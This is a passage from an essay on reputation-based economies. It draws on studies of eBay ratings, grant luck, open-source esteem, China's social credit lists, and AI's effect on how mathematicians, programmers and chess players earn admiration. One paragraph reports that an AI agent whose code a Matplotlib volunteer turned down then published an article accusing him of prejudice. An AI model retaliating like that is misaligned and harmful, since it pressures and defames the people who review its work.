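Trust can also support money. Duniter is software for running digital currencies in which each member regularly receives a share of newly created money, so anyone who could pass as ten people would receive ten shares. According to *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025), the currencies guard against this with a "web of trust", in which members certify one another under rules about the number, pattern and timing of certifications. Members of G1, the first of these currencies, vouch for one another as real, distinct people, but pay for things in the ordinary way. A post-scarcity society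 that gave everyone equal points for the lake or the concert hall would need a similar check.

Using a reputation score alongside money creates a new temptation to buy praise. If Ana's opinion can get Dan a better flat, and Ana relies on Ben's opinion, Dan has a reason to pay Ben to praise him. Doctorow's implants might detect that Ben didn't mean what he said. A system that only collects ratings could not, so the richest applicant would again have the best chance of getting the flat.

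## What has happened where reputation was used to reward people or ration things?

Nobody has run a whole economy on reputation, but people have often used it to do some of what Whuffie does in Doctorow's novel. Shopping sites publish ratings so that strangers will trade with one another, research councils favour scientists with good records, and programmers give away software that wins them admirers. A few companies and one very large government have tried to score people more generally. Everyone involved also had to earn money to live, so these cases show how reputation works alongside money but not how it would work alone.

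### Postcards on eBay

On the auction site eBay in the early 2000s, a buyer and a seller could rate each other plus, zero or minus after a sale. The site showed the number of people who had praised a seller minus the number who had complained. About half of buyers left a rating, though it took time and earned them nothing. Only about one per cent of sellers' ratings were negative.

Doctorow thinks eBay's ratings achieve little. He argues that most people on the site are honest, and that a telephone line for complaints would get rid of most of the others just as well. He also points out that ratings can't stop a fraudster who sells cheap things honestly for years, then lists a batch of expensive ones, takes the money and vanishes.

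In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) tested whether buyers would pay more to a seller with a good record. One of the researchers, John Swanson, was a postcard dealer with an eBay score above 2,000 and a single complaint. He sorted vintage postcards into 200 pairs of similar lots. A random draw decided which lot in each pair he would sell under his own name and which under one of seven new identities with no history. Buyers got the same service from every identity.

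Swanson sold 63 per cent of the lots under his own name and 56 per cent of the others. Buyers were willing to pay his established identity about 8 per cent more, or $1.23 on a typical $15 lot, though the true figure could be anywhere from roughly zero to 18 per cent. Former customers made up about a quarter of the bidding on the lots under his name and only a ninth of the bidding on the rest, so some of the premium may have come from people who remembered him and did not look at his score.

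The researchers then bought postcards from three of the new identities and left one or two complaints about each. In 35 further pairs of lots, the complaints made no measurable difference. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers saw only the total beside the seller's name and never clicked through to the comments. They cite another study in which complaints began to affect prices only after eBay started showing the percentage of positive ratings in 2003.

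Doctorow's complaints line could expel a crook, but it couldn't help a buyer choose between two honest sellers or reward the one who packs more carefully. The ratings apparently do a little of both. Doctorow's argument about the patient fraudster is stronger. At a premium of $1.23 a lot, a dealer would have to sell more than 4,000 lots of postcards to earn as much from his reputation as he could get by taking $5,000 for cameras that don't exist. The fear of losing his whole business probably does more than the premium to keep him honest.

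### When everybody has five stars

Ratings can also become less useful over time. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a website where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry, then rate them from one to five stars. The share of jobs that earned a perfect score rose from 33 to 85 per cent in six years. Ratings also rose at four other online marketplaces.

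Filippas and colleagues estimate that more than half of the rise in scores was inflation rather than better work. They compared the public ratings with private ones that the website had begun to collect, which it showed to neither the worker nor future employers. Over the same period, and for the same jobs, the private ratings fell while the public ones rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28 per cent gave that worker four or more stars in public. Employers who called the work "terrible" in their comments gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

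Their explanation is that a bad rating hurts the worker, and most employers don't like hurting people. Once kind employers stop giving three stars, a three-star rating looks worse, so the next employer is even more reluctant to give one. After ten months the website began publishing averages of the private ratings. Workers still couldn't tell which employer had given which rating, so employers had no more reason to fear revenge than before. But the private ratings immediately began to rise too, which means employers had evidently been protecting the workers as well as themselves.

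This is a problem for a reputation economy, because ratings inflate when they matter to the person who receives them. Someone with a bad rating on this website may lose a few jobs. If they could lose their home, most raters would feel much more pressure to be generous, though spiteful ones would not. If 85 per cent of people had a perfect score, the score would be useful only for screening out the lowest-rated people. Doctorow's implants avoid this problem because nobody in the Bitchun Society chooses what to report.

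### To those who have

*The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), by the American sociologist Robert Merton, is the best-known account of how esteem accumulates. When a famous scientist and an unknown one make the same discovery or write a paper together, the famous one gets most of the credit. Merton named this after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have are given more and those who have little lose even that. Sociologists also call it cumulative advantage, meaning that early success brings further success beyond what merit explains. Much of Merton's evidence came from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel prizewinners, and he later wrote that the paper should have listed her as a co-author.

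Merton also described the "forty-first chair". The French Academy has forty seats, so in every generation it has left out writers as good as some of its members, and the Nobel committees leave out scientists in the same way. He saw some benefit in the Matthew effect, because scientists can't read everything and a famous name helps them notice an important paper.

It is hard to tell from careers alone how much of this is unfair. A scientist who keeps winning prizes may have been lucky to become famous early, or she may just be very good. Researchers have found ways around this difficulty, although Doctorow's complaint that nobody can measure merit makes it look hopeless.

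Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The website assigned the others at random to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so the researchers could compare how the songs' popularity developed in eight groups with the same starting point.

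They measured a song's quality by its popularity among the visitors who couldn't see download counts. In all eight worlds, the gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider than it was among those visitors. The hits also differed from world to world. Duncan Watts, one of the three, later gave the example of a song that ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. In a second experiment, the website listed the songs in order of popularity, and success became both more unequal and harder to predict.

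The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere on the chart. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the order of the chart for 12,207 new participants. Most songs then rose or fell in line with the false chart, but some of the very best recovered.

Careers last longer than a visit to a music website, and people, unlike songs, can be discouraged by rejection. Arnout van de Rijt and three other researchers therefore gave out successes at random on real websites, in experiments that Healy (2014) describes in *success breeds success up to a point*. The table combines his figures with some from a summary by the State University of New York, where van de Rijt worked.

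| Website | What the researchers gave at random | Further success | With the gift | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | A donation to a new project | Another donation | 70% | 39% |
| Epinions (product reviews) | A "very helpful" rating | Rated "very helpful" within two weeks | 90% | 77% |
| Wikipedia | An award to a productive editor | Another award within five months | 40% | 31% |
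| Change.org (petitions) | Twelve signatures | Another signature | 66% | 52% |

A larger gift did not help much more than a small one. In a further test on Kickstarter, 32 per cent of projects with no gift found a donor, compared with 74 per cent of those with one donation and 87 per cent of those with four, and the difference between the last two figures could be chance. Starting signatures had a tiny effect on petitions. In *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) posted 400 petitions with between 5 and 59 starting signatures and calculated that it took about 150 of them to attract one more.

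According to *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, similar studies suggest that a lucky success multiplies a person's later rate of success by a fairly constant factor. If so, the lucky person's lead over a less lucky one keeps growing, but the ratio between their successes does not grow without limit.

### Just above the line

The strongest evidence about careers comes from the Netherlands, where the national research council ranks applications for an early-career grant of €250,000 and funds those above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off have almost identical scores, so chance largely decides which of them win. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) followed both groups for years.

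Of the applicants just above the funding cutoff, 26 per cent later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 per cent of those just below. After eight years the narrow winners had collected about €180,000 more, not counting the first grant. They were also more likely to have become full professors (28 per cent, compared with 19 per cent of the narrow losers). The extra money doesn't seem to have made them better scientists, at least as measured by publications and citations, because the two groups' records remained about as similar as they had been at the start.

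Much of the gap arose because the narrow losers were less likely to apply for the mid-career grant. Only 40 per cent ever did, compared with 59 per cent of the narrow winners, although the losers hadn't left science or moved abroad. Some had presumably concluded that they weren't good enough.

The Dutch figures may be unusually large. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on about 110,000 applications to fourteen programmes in Europe and North America. Narrow winners got a later grant 20 per cent of the time and narrow losers 18 per cent. Nearly all of the advantage seemed to come from winners applying again, and reviewers did not favour people who had won before. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that British medical researchers who won early grants also brought in more money later but produced no more or better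 work overall, though the women who won gained in citations.

Luck therefore matters more when competitors are closely matched. Among applicants for research grants in the Netherlands, Bol and colleagues attribute about 40 per cent of the difference in later funding between the best and worst to winning the first grant. Most of the rest is associated with the applicants' original scores. A very good scientist will usually beat a poor one, as a very good song does. But when two people have about the same ability, early luck can matter more than anything either of them does.

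A reputation economy would often have to choose between people with similar scores. Most of those competing for the best harbour flat or the last seat at a premiere would have high scores, and the small differences between them would be partly accidental, which is another reason to prefer a lottery.

### Working for esteem

Some people do seem to work for reputation instead of pay. In "Homesteading the Noosphere" (1998), the American programmer Eric Raymond argued that this was true of people who write open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. He thought that people trade when things are scarce but compete by giving when they have plenty. Programmers had all the disk space, bandwidth and computing power they needed, so in his view they could compete only for the respect of other programmers. He compared them to chiefs at a potlatch. Raymond was describing Doctorow's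 premise at work in one small community, five years before the novel came out.

Raymond's evidence was the programmers' customs. Open-source licences let anyone "fork" a project (copy the code and start a rival version), but programmers disapproved of forking without a very good reason. They also thought it shameful to remove a person's name from a project's history. Raymond explained both customs as ways of protecting the credit people had earned.

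In "Some Simple Economics of Open Source" (2002), the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued that programmers contribute to open-source projects partly to advance their careers. Outsiders can't tell who wrote the clever parts of a company's private code, but open-source code is public and carries its author's name, so it advertises the author's skill to employers and investors. Lerner and Tirole accepted that programmers also enjoy the admiration of their peers, but on their account a good reputation eventually leads to a salary.

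Studies of programmers give some support to each side. Il-Horn Hann and colleagues found that contributors to Apache, a widely used web server, earned 14 to 29 per cent more in their jobs if they had reached a higher rank in the project, which fits Lerner and Tirole's theory. The number of contributions made no difference by itself. But when Karim Lakhani and Robert Wolf asked 684 programmers to pick their main reasons for contributing, 45 per cent chose intellectual stimulation, 18 per cent chose professional status, and 11 per cent chose their reputation among other open-source programmers. Respondents may have been reluctant to admit to vanity, but the survey suggests that both theories underrate how much programmers enjoy programming. About 40 per cent of those surveyed were also being paid for the work.

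The abundance Raymond described was also limited to computing. His programmers still had to pay rent, and many could work unpaid in the evenings because they had paid jobs during the day. Full automation would remove the motive that Lerner and Tirole describe, since there would be no employers to impress, but the one Raymond describes might survive.

Wikipedia is a better place to study reputation apart from career rewards, because most editors use pseudonyms and can't easily show their work to an employer. Editors thank one another with "barnstars", small pictures posted on a user's page. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) took 200 editors from the most productive one per cent who had never received a barnstar, and gave one to a random half of them. Over the next 90 days, the typical editor with a barnstar made 60 per cent more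 edits than the typical editor without one. Other users then gave further barnstars to twelve editors in the first group and two in the second. Those twelve had not been working harder than the rest of their group, so they probably received the extra awards because they already had one.

A free picture therefore got people to do a good deal of extra work, which is very encouraging for Doctorow's premise. But the other hundred editors had been among the most active people on the site without ever getting a barnstar, and 86 of them kept editing during the experiment without one. Esteem increased editors' effort but can hardly have been the main reason for it.

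Volunteer projects also use reputation to ration authority. At Apache, existing members vote on which contributors may change the official code directly, based on the work they have seen them do. As with the conductor's post, everyone gains if this authority goes to the right people. Anyone who thinks the members have chosen badly can copy the code and develop it separately, as the walkaways rebuild their tavern, though most users will probably stay with the original.

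Wilson and De Paoli (2019) argue in *On the ethical and political agency of online reputation systems* that the usual designs treat reputation as a kind of capital, which individuals build up, lose and sometimes spend. They think this suits a marketplace but may do harm in a support group or a site where people help one another. They did not measure what happens to such groups, but their argument fits Doctorow's novel *Walkaway*, where leaderboards lead to fistfights among the builders.

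### A score for everybody

For a while, some people expected online reputation to have much wider uses. *Your Reputation Online* (Themes, 2005) predicted that a fairer system of merit, creativity and good nature would increasingly supplement or even replace money on the web.

The Whuffie Bank, a non-profit start-up from 2009, tried to put Doctorow's idea of Whuffie into practice. According to Futurismic's *First Bank of Whuffie*, it calculated people's scores from how often others reposted them on Twitter or liked their posts on Facebook, giving more weight to some endorsers than others. Users could also pay one another in Whuffies, for instance by offering 100 for help with drawing a logo. Futurismic thought that people would cheat too easily, since publicists on Twitter already spent their days reposting one another.

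Payments caused a further problem for the Whuffie Bank, which never caught on. If someone pays 100 Whuffies for a logo, the designer's balance rises though nobody admires them any more than before, and the buyer's falls though they did nothing wrong. A balance that people can spend soon stops measuring what others think of them. Doctorow's fictional Whuffie avoids this because nobody can transfer it.

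From 2008, the San Francisco company Klout scored social media users from 1 to 100 for their influence, and businesses offered free goods and upgrades to people with high scores. In 2012 the journalist Seth Stevenson reported in *Wired* that Sam Fiorella, a marketing consultant with 15 years' experience, had interviewed for a job at a Toronto agency. The interviewer looked up his score, which was 34, and soon ended the conversation. The agency hired someone with a score of 67. Fiorella spent six months raising his score to 72, and he got more job offers and speaking invitations as it rose.

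Fiorella had learned how to raise his score under a formula that Klout kept secret and sometimes changed. He is unlikely to have become twice as good at marketing in six months. A change to the formula in 2011 lowered many users' scores overnight and caused an outcry. Lithium Technologies bought Klout in 2014 and closed it in 2018.

In September 2015 the founders of Peeple announced an app that would let people rate anyone they knew from one to five stars. As Doctorow tells it, critics pointed out that a mob could ruin a stranger's life by giving them one star. The founders responded by promising that nobody would appear on the app without agreeing to it, and that people could hide bad reviews of themselves. Doctorow compared this to a restaurant guide with no negative reviews. A version came out in 2016 and attracted few users.

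Peeple's founders had to decide, as anyone who scores people does, whether to let people refuse or edit their scores. If people can, nobody learns much from the scores, but if they can't, strangers have power over them that they never agreed to. A private company can't easily impose scores that people can't refuse or edit, but a government might.

### China's social credit system

China does not give each citizen a single national score, though many people believe it does. They think the score falls if someone jaywalks or has the wrong friends. Doctorow described something like it in 2016 and expected the score to become compulsory within a decade, and Wilson and De Paoli wrote in 2019 of an attempt to reduce people to a single measure. Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar at Yale who translates Chinese laws, has spent years pointing out that no such score exists.

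Confusion about social credit in China comes from lumping separate schemes together. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for a "social credit system" by 2020, under which government departments would keep and share records of who had broken laws and contracts. The plan did not include scores for citizens. In 2015 Ant Financial, which runs the payment service Alipay, launched Sesame Credit, which gave users a score between 350 and 950 based partly on their contacts. Sesame Credit was a voluntary commercial scheme, more like a loyalty card, and people with high scores could hire a bicycle without paying a deposit. In 2017 the central bank refused to license it as a credit bureau.

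Several dozen cities also tried their own scores. Rongcheng, on the east coast, started each resident with 1,000 points, then added some for things like volunteering and took some away for offences such as bad driving. Residents with high scores got benefits such as cheaper heating. These schemes come closest to the common picture, but they were local, and most residents elsewhere took little notice of them. In 2019 the national planning agency said cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them, and in 2021 Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary.

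China's national social credit system deals mostly with companies. Every registered business has an 18-digit code, and regulators link any record of tax evasion, unsafe food or unpaid wages to that code. The system affects individuals mostly through blacklists, and the courts run the largest one. Since 2013 the Supreme People's Court has published the names of people who are able to obey a judgment against them, usually to pay a debt, but don't. People on the list may not buy plane tickets or seats on the fastest trains, stay in luxury hotels or send their children to expensive private schools. By mid-2019 the authorities had blocked about 27 million air ticket purchases. In 2024 the courts added some 2.5 million names to the list and removed about 2.8 million.

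Xin Dai, a legal scholar at Peking University, has called this a "reputation state", in which a government that struggles to enforce its laws uses publicity to help enforce them. Scholars in China and abroad have objected that departments punished people for trivial offences or twice for the same one, and that some people learned they were on a list only when they tried to buy a ticket. The State Council responded in December 2020 with rules that forbid departments to record or punish conduct without a legal basis. Since then the government has published national lists of what officials may record and which penalties they may impose. In March 2025 the Communist Party and the State Council issued guidelines that repeat these limits and call for easier ways to clear a record.

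The lists are still harsh, and the courts that run the largest one are not independent of the Party. But the lists work very differently from Whuffie, because they don't depend on what anyone thinks of the person. Someone who ignores a court order to repay a loan can lose the right to fly, however popular he is.

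## What happens to reputation when machines do the admired work?

Unlike China's blacklists, a score like Whuffie works only if people do things that others admire. Julius earned his first Whuffie with symphonies and theses, and no machine in the Bitchun Society composes better than he does. Banks did consider machines that could compete with artists. In *Look to Windward*, Ziller asks the Mind that runs his Orbital whether a Mind could write a symphony to match his, and it answers that it could. It then compares him to a climber who struggles up a mountain for days and finds picnickers at the top who came by aircraft.

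Mathematicians and programmers now face Ziller's question, because AI systems have begun to do much of the work their peers used to admire them for. This can affect reputation in two separate ways. People may no longer be able to tell from a piece of work how able its author is. They may also come to admire different things, because they no longer need the ability they used to admire.

Machines can make people admire a skill less, or make it harder to tell who has it, and either can happen without the other. After pocket calculators became common, a teacher could still find out who was quick at mental arithmetic by taking the calculators away, but fewer people cared. People still admire strong chess players, but when a stranger beats them online, they can't be sure the stranger isn't copying moves from a program.

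### Proving theorems

Mathematicians have long ranked one another largely by who proved what first. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes colleagues who complain about this in private but feel obliged not to in public. The complaint is partly about the English mathematician G.H. Hardy, who wrote in 1940 that explaining other people's mathematics was work for second-rate minds.

In 2026 AI systems took over much of the work of proving theorems in mathematics. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the field's most famous open problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote soon afterwards that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems and withdrew three of them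 for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions how they felt about AI in mathematics. Almost all the answers in their paper, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, came before the October release. The table gives some of the results, as reported in Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) and Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026).

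| Question | Gloomier answer | Brighter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, over the last couple of months | Fell: 70% | Rose: 9% |
| Getting a tenure-track job | Harder: 76% | Easier: 7% |
| Motivation to do research | Lower: 77% | Higher: 10% |
| Using AI for research | Dislike it: 55% | Like it: 31% |

About three quarters also said they would be unhappy if an AI system solved a problem they had worked on. Although 81 per cent had considered changing their plans because of AI, only 8 per cent had decided to.

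The respondents chose to take part, so the survey may overrepresent people upset about AI. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that many of the more than 20 mathematicians interviewed in Philadelphia that summer were surprisingly optimistic, though those conversations came before the September announcement. Much of the gloom is also about money. One respondent asked whether a university would choose a postdoc costing $40,000 a year or an AI budget of $2,000 for a professor, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026). Nobody would need the postdoc's salary in a post-scarcity society, so the survey is weaker evidence about esteem than its percentages suggest.

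### Secrets and credit

Respondents' comments are more useful here. In one, a research group showed a visitor a problem they had been stuck on for months and agreed with him to work on it together without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed the head of the group a complete AI-generated proof. Other respondents said they had stopped talking about unfinished work at conferences or suggesting future research at the end of their papers.

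Mathematicians have kept secrets to protect their reputations before. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) recounts that in sixteenth-century Italy they won jobs through public duels, in which each set the other equations to solve, so a man who knew a new formula kept it to himself. Niccolò Tartaglia beat a rival in 1535 because he had worked out how to solve certain cubic equations. He later told Girolamo Cardano the method under a promise of secrecy, and was furious when Cardano published it. Mathematicians could later be more open partly because stealing an idea took a long time. A colleague who overheard a half-formed conjecture might have needed a year to prove it, but with AI might now need only an afternoon.

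Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* describes a mathematician who used AI to make a discovery that another team was still working towards. She invited the team to write a joint paper instead of publishing first, but they had to rely on her good manners for their share of the credit.

Credit was already in dispute before the survey. In *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Howlett, 2026), the mathematician Steven Miller accuses OpenAI of effectively plagiarizing him. OpenAI had announced ten results, one of them on how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of very many dimensions. That result depends on an argument that Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, which the company's paper presented as new. Another result combined ideas from 2016 and 2019 papers that Andreas Thom co-wrote. Thom called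 the new proof "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio, who works in the same area, blamed the company's publicity, which had claimed that nobody had made progress on the problems for a decade, and thought OpenAI's own mathematicians had tried to give proper credit. OpenAI later corrected the wording.

Citations are the nearest thing mathematics has to Whuffie, and when a machine recombines mathematicians' ideas into a proof, they can miss out on credit even if the proof is right and useful. Better software could probably trace most of the borrowed ideas. It is harder to say how much admiration someone deserves when their lemma was one of forty that a machine tried.

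### Judging the person instead of the paper

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect the "ownership culture" of priority and publication lists to end. They want departments to use talks, discussions and oral examinations in hiring, and to stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability. This is a sensible way to judge ability, since someone who doesn't understand a proof will have trouble answering questions about it at a blackboard.

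It is unclear whether others will go on admiring people who understand proofs they didn't find. Several mathematicians think they should. Aougab (2026) argues in *Navigating the AI crisis* that mathematics is by definition something humans do, and Tristan Buckmaster told an audience at MIT in November that mathematics needs human understanding to be important (Chu, 2026, *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*). Euclid is a precedent, since people still remember him mostly for organizing what others had found. William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, wrote in 2010 that mathematicians really produce clarity and understanding, and that theorems are only a means to them.

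In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checked code, and mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere have begun writing a version that people can follow. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, expects people to keep deciding which of the many new results matter, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

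More than half of the young mathematicians who answered the survey would rather leave the field than spend their careers explaining machine-made proofs. Some doubted that anybody would pay for it, and expected AI to do the explaining soon too. Respondents had gone into mathematics mainly to understand something deeply or to create and enjoy beauty, and solving problems came third. When a machine solves a problem, people can still do the first two, at least in principle. But one respondent compared an AI proof to a perfectly safe bridge between two mountain tops, and said that people who had never touched the rock in the valley would not know why the bridge had to stand there.

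### Volunteers

Hobbyists who decompile video games have no careers at stake. They reconstruct readable source code from a finished game, which used to take a team years. The website decomp.dev, which opened in 2024, listed these projects and showed what percentage of each game the volunteers had rebuilt. In October 2026 its pseudonymous founder, Encounter, announced that it was closing.

Encounter accepts that AI can speed up the work a great deal and doesn't object to it as such. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) describes Encounter's complaint about the percentages. Watching them rise was fun "when every fraction of a percent took real human effort", but people could now raise them by paying for computing time, which made it "a hollow numbers game". Some people copied unfinished projects, had AI complete them, and released the results as their own. Raymond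 described in 1998 how open-source programmers disapproved of such rival copies, but that taboo was easier to maintain when finishing a copy took months.

The percentage used to measure both how much of a game had been decompiled and how much work somebody had put in. It still measures the first accurately. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* reports that the public index is closing, but the separate projects can continue. According to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Encounter also wrote that the point of decompiling had always been to learn how beloved games work. Anyone can still do that, but it is harder to get others to notice.

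Maintainers of open-source software met a related problem earlier. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data, had paid rewards for reports of security flaws since 2019. The share of reports that described real flaws fell from more than 15 per cent to below 5 per cent in 2025, as people sent in confident, well-written reports that AI had made up, and Stenberg ended the rewards in January 2026. A few months later he said that good reports, also found with AI, were arriving so fast that he spent hours a day on them. Better AI had improved the reports, but Stenberg could still tell little from them about the people who sent them, and his attention was scarcer than ever.

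Another case involved a chance to earn a reputation. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps run the charting software Matplotlib, turned down a contribution from an AI agent because the project had reserved the task for human beginners to learn on. The agent then published an article accusing him of prejudice. Its code may well have been fine, but Matplotlib needed the new contributor more than the code. The walkaways' tavern was in a similar position, with more people willing to work than good jobs to give them.

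Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, has the closest thing to a Whuffie score. Users earn ten points for each vote in favour of their answer and fifteen more if the person who asked accepts it, and those with enough points may edit or close other people's questions. Users posted around 200,000 questions a month in 2014, and fewer than 4,000 in December 2025.

AI can't be the only cause of this decline. The number had begun to fall years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and many newcomers found the site unfriendly. To isolate ChatGPT's effect, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, since ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Relative to these, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter within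 six months of ChatGPT's release.

Veteran users keep their points, but newcomers have few questions left to answer for points of their own. The chatbots learned partly from the veterans' answers. When the company agreed in 2024 to supply its content to OpenAI, some users tried to delete or deface what they had written, and moderators restored it. As with Miller's argument about packing balls, other people still benefit from the work after its author is no longer thanked for it.

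### Chess

Chess players have lived with superior machines for much longer. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and the strongest programs are probably at least 700 points above that. Under the standard Elo formula, a player that far behind can expect to score fewer than two points in a hundred games.

Chess has nevertheless flourished. The website Chess.com passed 200 million registered accounts in 2025, although many are idle and many were opened because of the pandemic and a television drama. When 18-year-old Gukesh Dommaraju won the world championship in 2024, the prize fund was $2.5 million and crowds met him at the airport in India. Programs have even made chess easier to watch, because a bar beside the board shows beginners who is winning.

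Chess differs from mathematics in that nobody needs the moves themselves. People want to know which of two players is better, and a computer can't answer that by beating both. Mathematicians want a proof because it settles a question, so once a machine has proved a result, a second proof is worth much less. Running is valued both as a contest and as a way to get things done, so cars put messengers who ran for a living out of work but did no harm to the hundred metres.

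Correspondence chess is a good test of this explanation. Players have days to consider each move, and the international federation allows them to consult computers. Nearly every game in recent world championship finals has ended in a draw, and few people follow them. The pieces and rules are the same as in Gukesh's match, but spectators can no longer learn much about the players from the result.

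Admiration for chess players depends heavily on keeping machines out of their games. In 2022 Carlsen withdrew from a tournament after losing to Hans Niemann, and later said he believed Niemann had cheated. Niemann denied cheating over the board but admitted cheating online when he was younger. Organizers now scan players for hidden devices. When a good performance is no longer enough to prove a person's skill, a contest can still work if someone is willing to supervise it, as examiners do in an oral examination.

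Being the best human doesn't satisfy everyone. The South Korean go champion Lee Sedol lost four of five games to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that even the top player would face something that could not be defeated. Some mathematicians argue, as an essay in Boston Review sets out, that AI solved go, that mathematics is also a game, and that AI will therefore solve mathematics. The German Mathematical Society rejected the comparison in November, saying that mathematics is not a closed system like a board game. If the society is right, mathematicians may always have new questions to ask, but they can't expect to keep their standing in the way chess players did.

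### Where the admiration might go

Mathematicians could organize more contests, and school olympiads already work like chess tournaments. But only one person can be champion, while any number of people on Stack Overflow could each earn esteem by solving a stranger's problem. If esteem moved from useful work to contests, more of it would become a positional good.

Live performance has a longer history of competing with machines, since musicians have competed with recordings for over a century. Taylor Swift's Eras Tour grossed about $2 billion in 2023 and 2024, although fans could hear the same songs at home. But thousands of American musicians who had accompanied silent films lost their jobs when films gained sound at the end of the 1920s. People still admired performers, but they admired a smaller number more intensely.

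Americans have rated nurses the most honest and ethical profession in nearly every Gallup poll on the question since 1999, yet surveys of occupational prestige put nurses well below doctors. Patients may rank the two professions differently once machines make diagnostic skill widely available, but nobody has yet seen this happen.

All of this is based on a short record. Chess players have had almost thirty years to adjust, but the mathematicians had a few weeks before they answered the survey, and the account of decomp.dev comes mainly from one disappointed founder.

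The clearest change so far is that reputation depends more on personal acquaintance. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released a tool called Vouch, which stops people from contributing code to a project until somebody the project trusts has vouched for them. Like Etingof and Gerovitch's interviews, it replaces evidence from the work with evidence from people who know the author. This makes it harder for people without connections to gain a reputation. The Indian clerk Srinivasa Ramanujan had none when he made his name by writing to Hardy in 1913. Hardy decided that the theorems in the letter must be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. A mathematician who received such a letter today would have to meet the sender before judging his ability.

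## How far do these stories shape the debate about AI?

Nobody has seen an economy in which AI does all the work, so people who want to describe one often point to a novel. Lately they have usually chosen Banks's Culture books, largely because Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, keeps recommending them.

Someone who mentions a novel may only be illustrating a forecast they would have made anyway. The novel matters more if it changed what they believe or build, and more still if it changed what a government does. Those effects are harder to establish, because doing so requires knowing what people would have believed or done without the book.

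### Musk and the Culture

In June 2018 Musk described himself on Twitter as "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" (quoted in Carroll, *Elon Musk Just Doesn't Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*). He brought Banks's novels into the AI debate on 2 November 2023, in a public conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, after a summit on AI safety. Musk said that nobody would need a job and that everybody would receive a "universal high income" (Taylor 2023, *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*). He also urged people to read Banks (the blog A Very Public Sociologist, 2023). Data Center Dynamics complained that neither Musk nor the novels explain how society would get from capitalism to plenty.

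At the VivaTech conference in Paris in 2024, a student asked Musk whether he worried about AI taking his own job. According to the transcript in Language Log's *The future of AI*, he put the chance of a good outcome at about 80 per cent. In that outcome, everyone could have any goods and services they wanted, and the hard question would be whether their lives had meaning. Musk mentioned Banks only at the end, when he called the Culture books the most accurate portrayal of a future with superintelligent AI. In that answer, at least, he used the novels to illustrate a forecast he had already given. The linguist Mark Liberman, who posted the transcript, thinks Banks has motivated Musk since his student days. He may be right, but one conference answer isn't enough evidence to tell.

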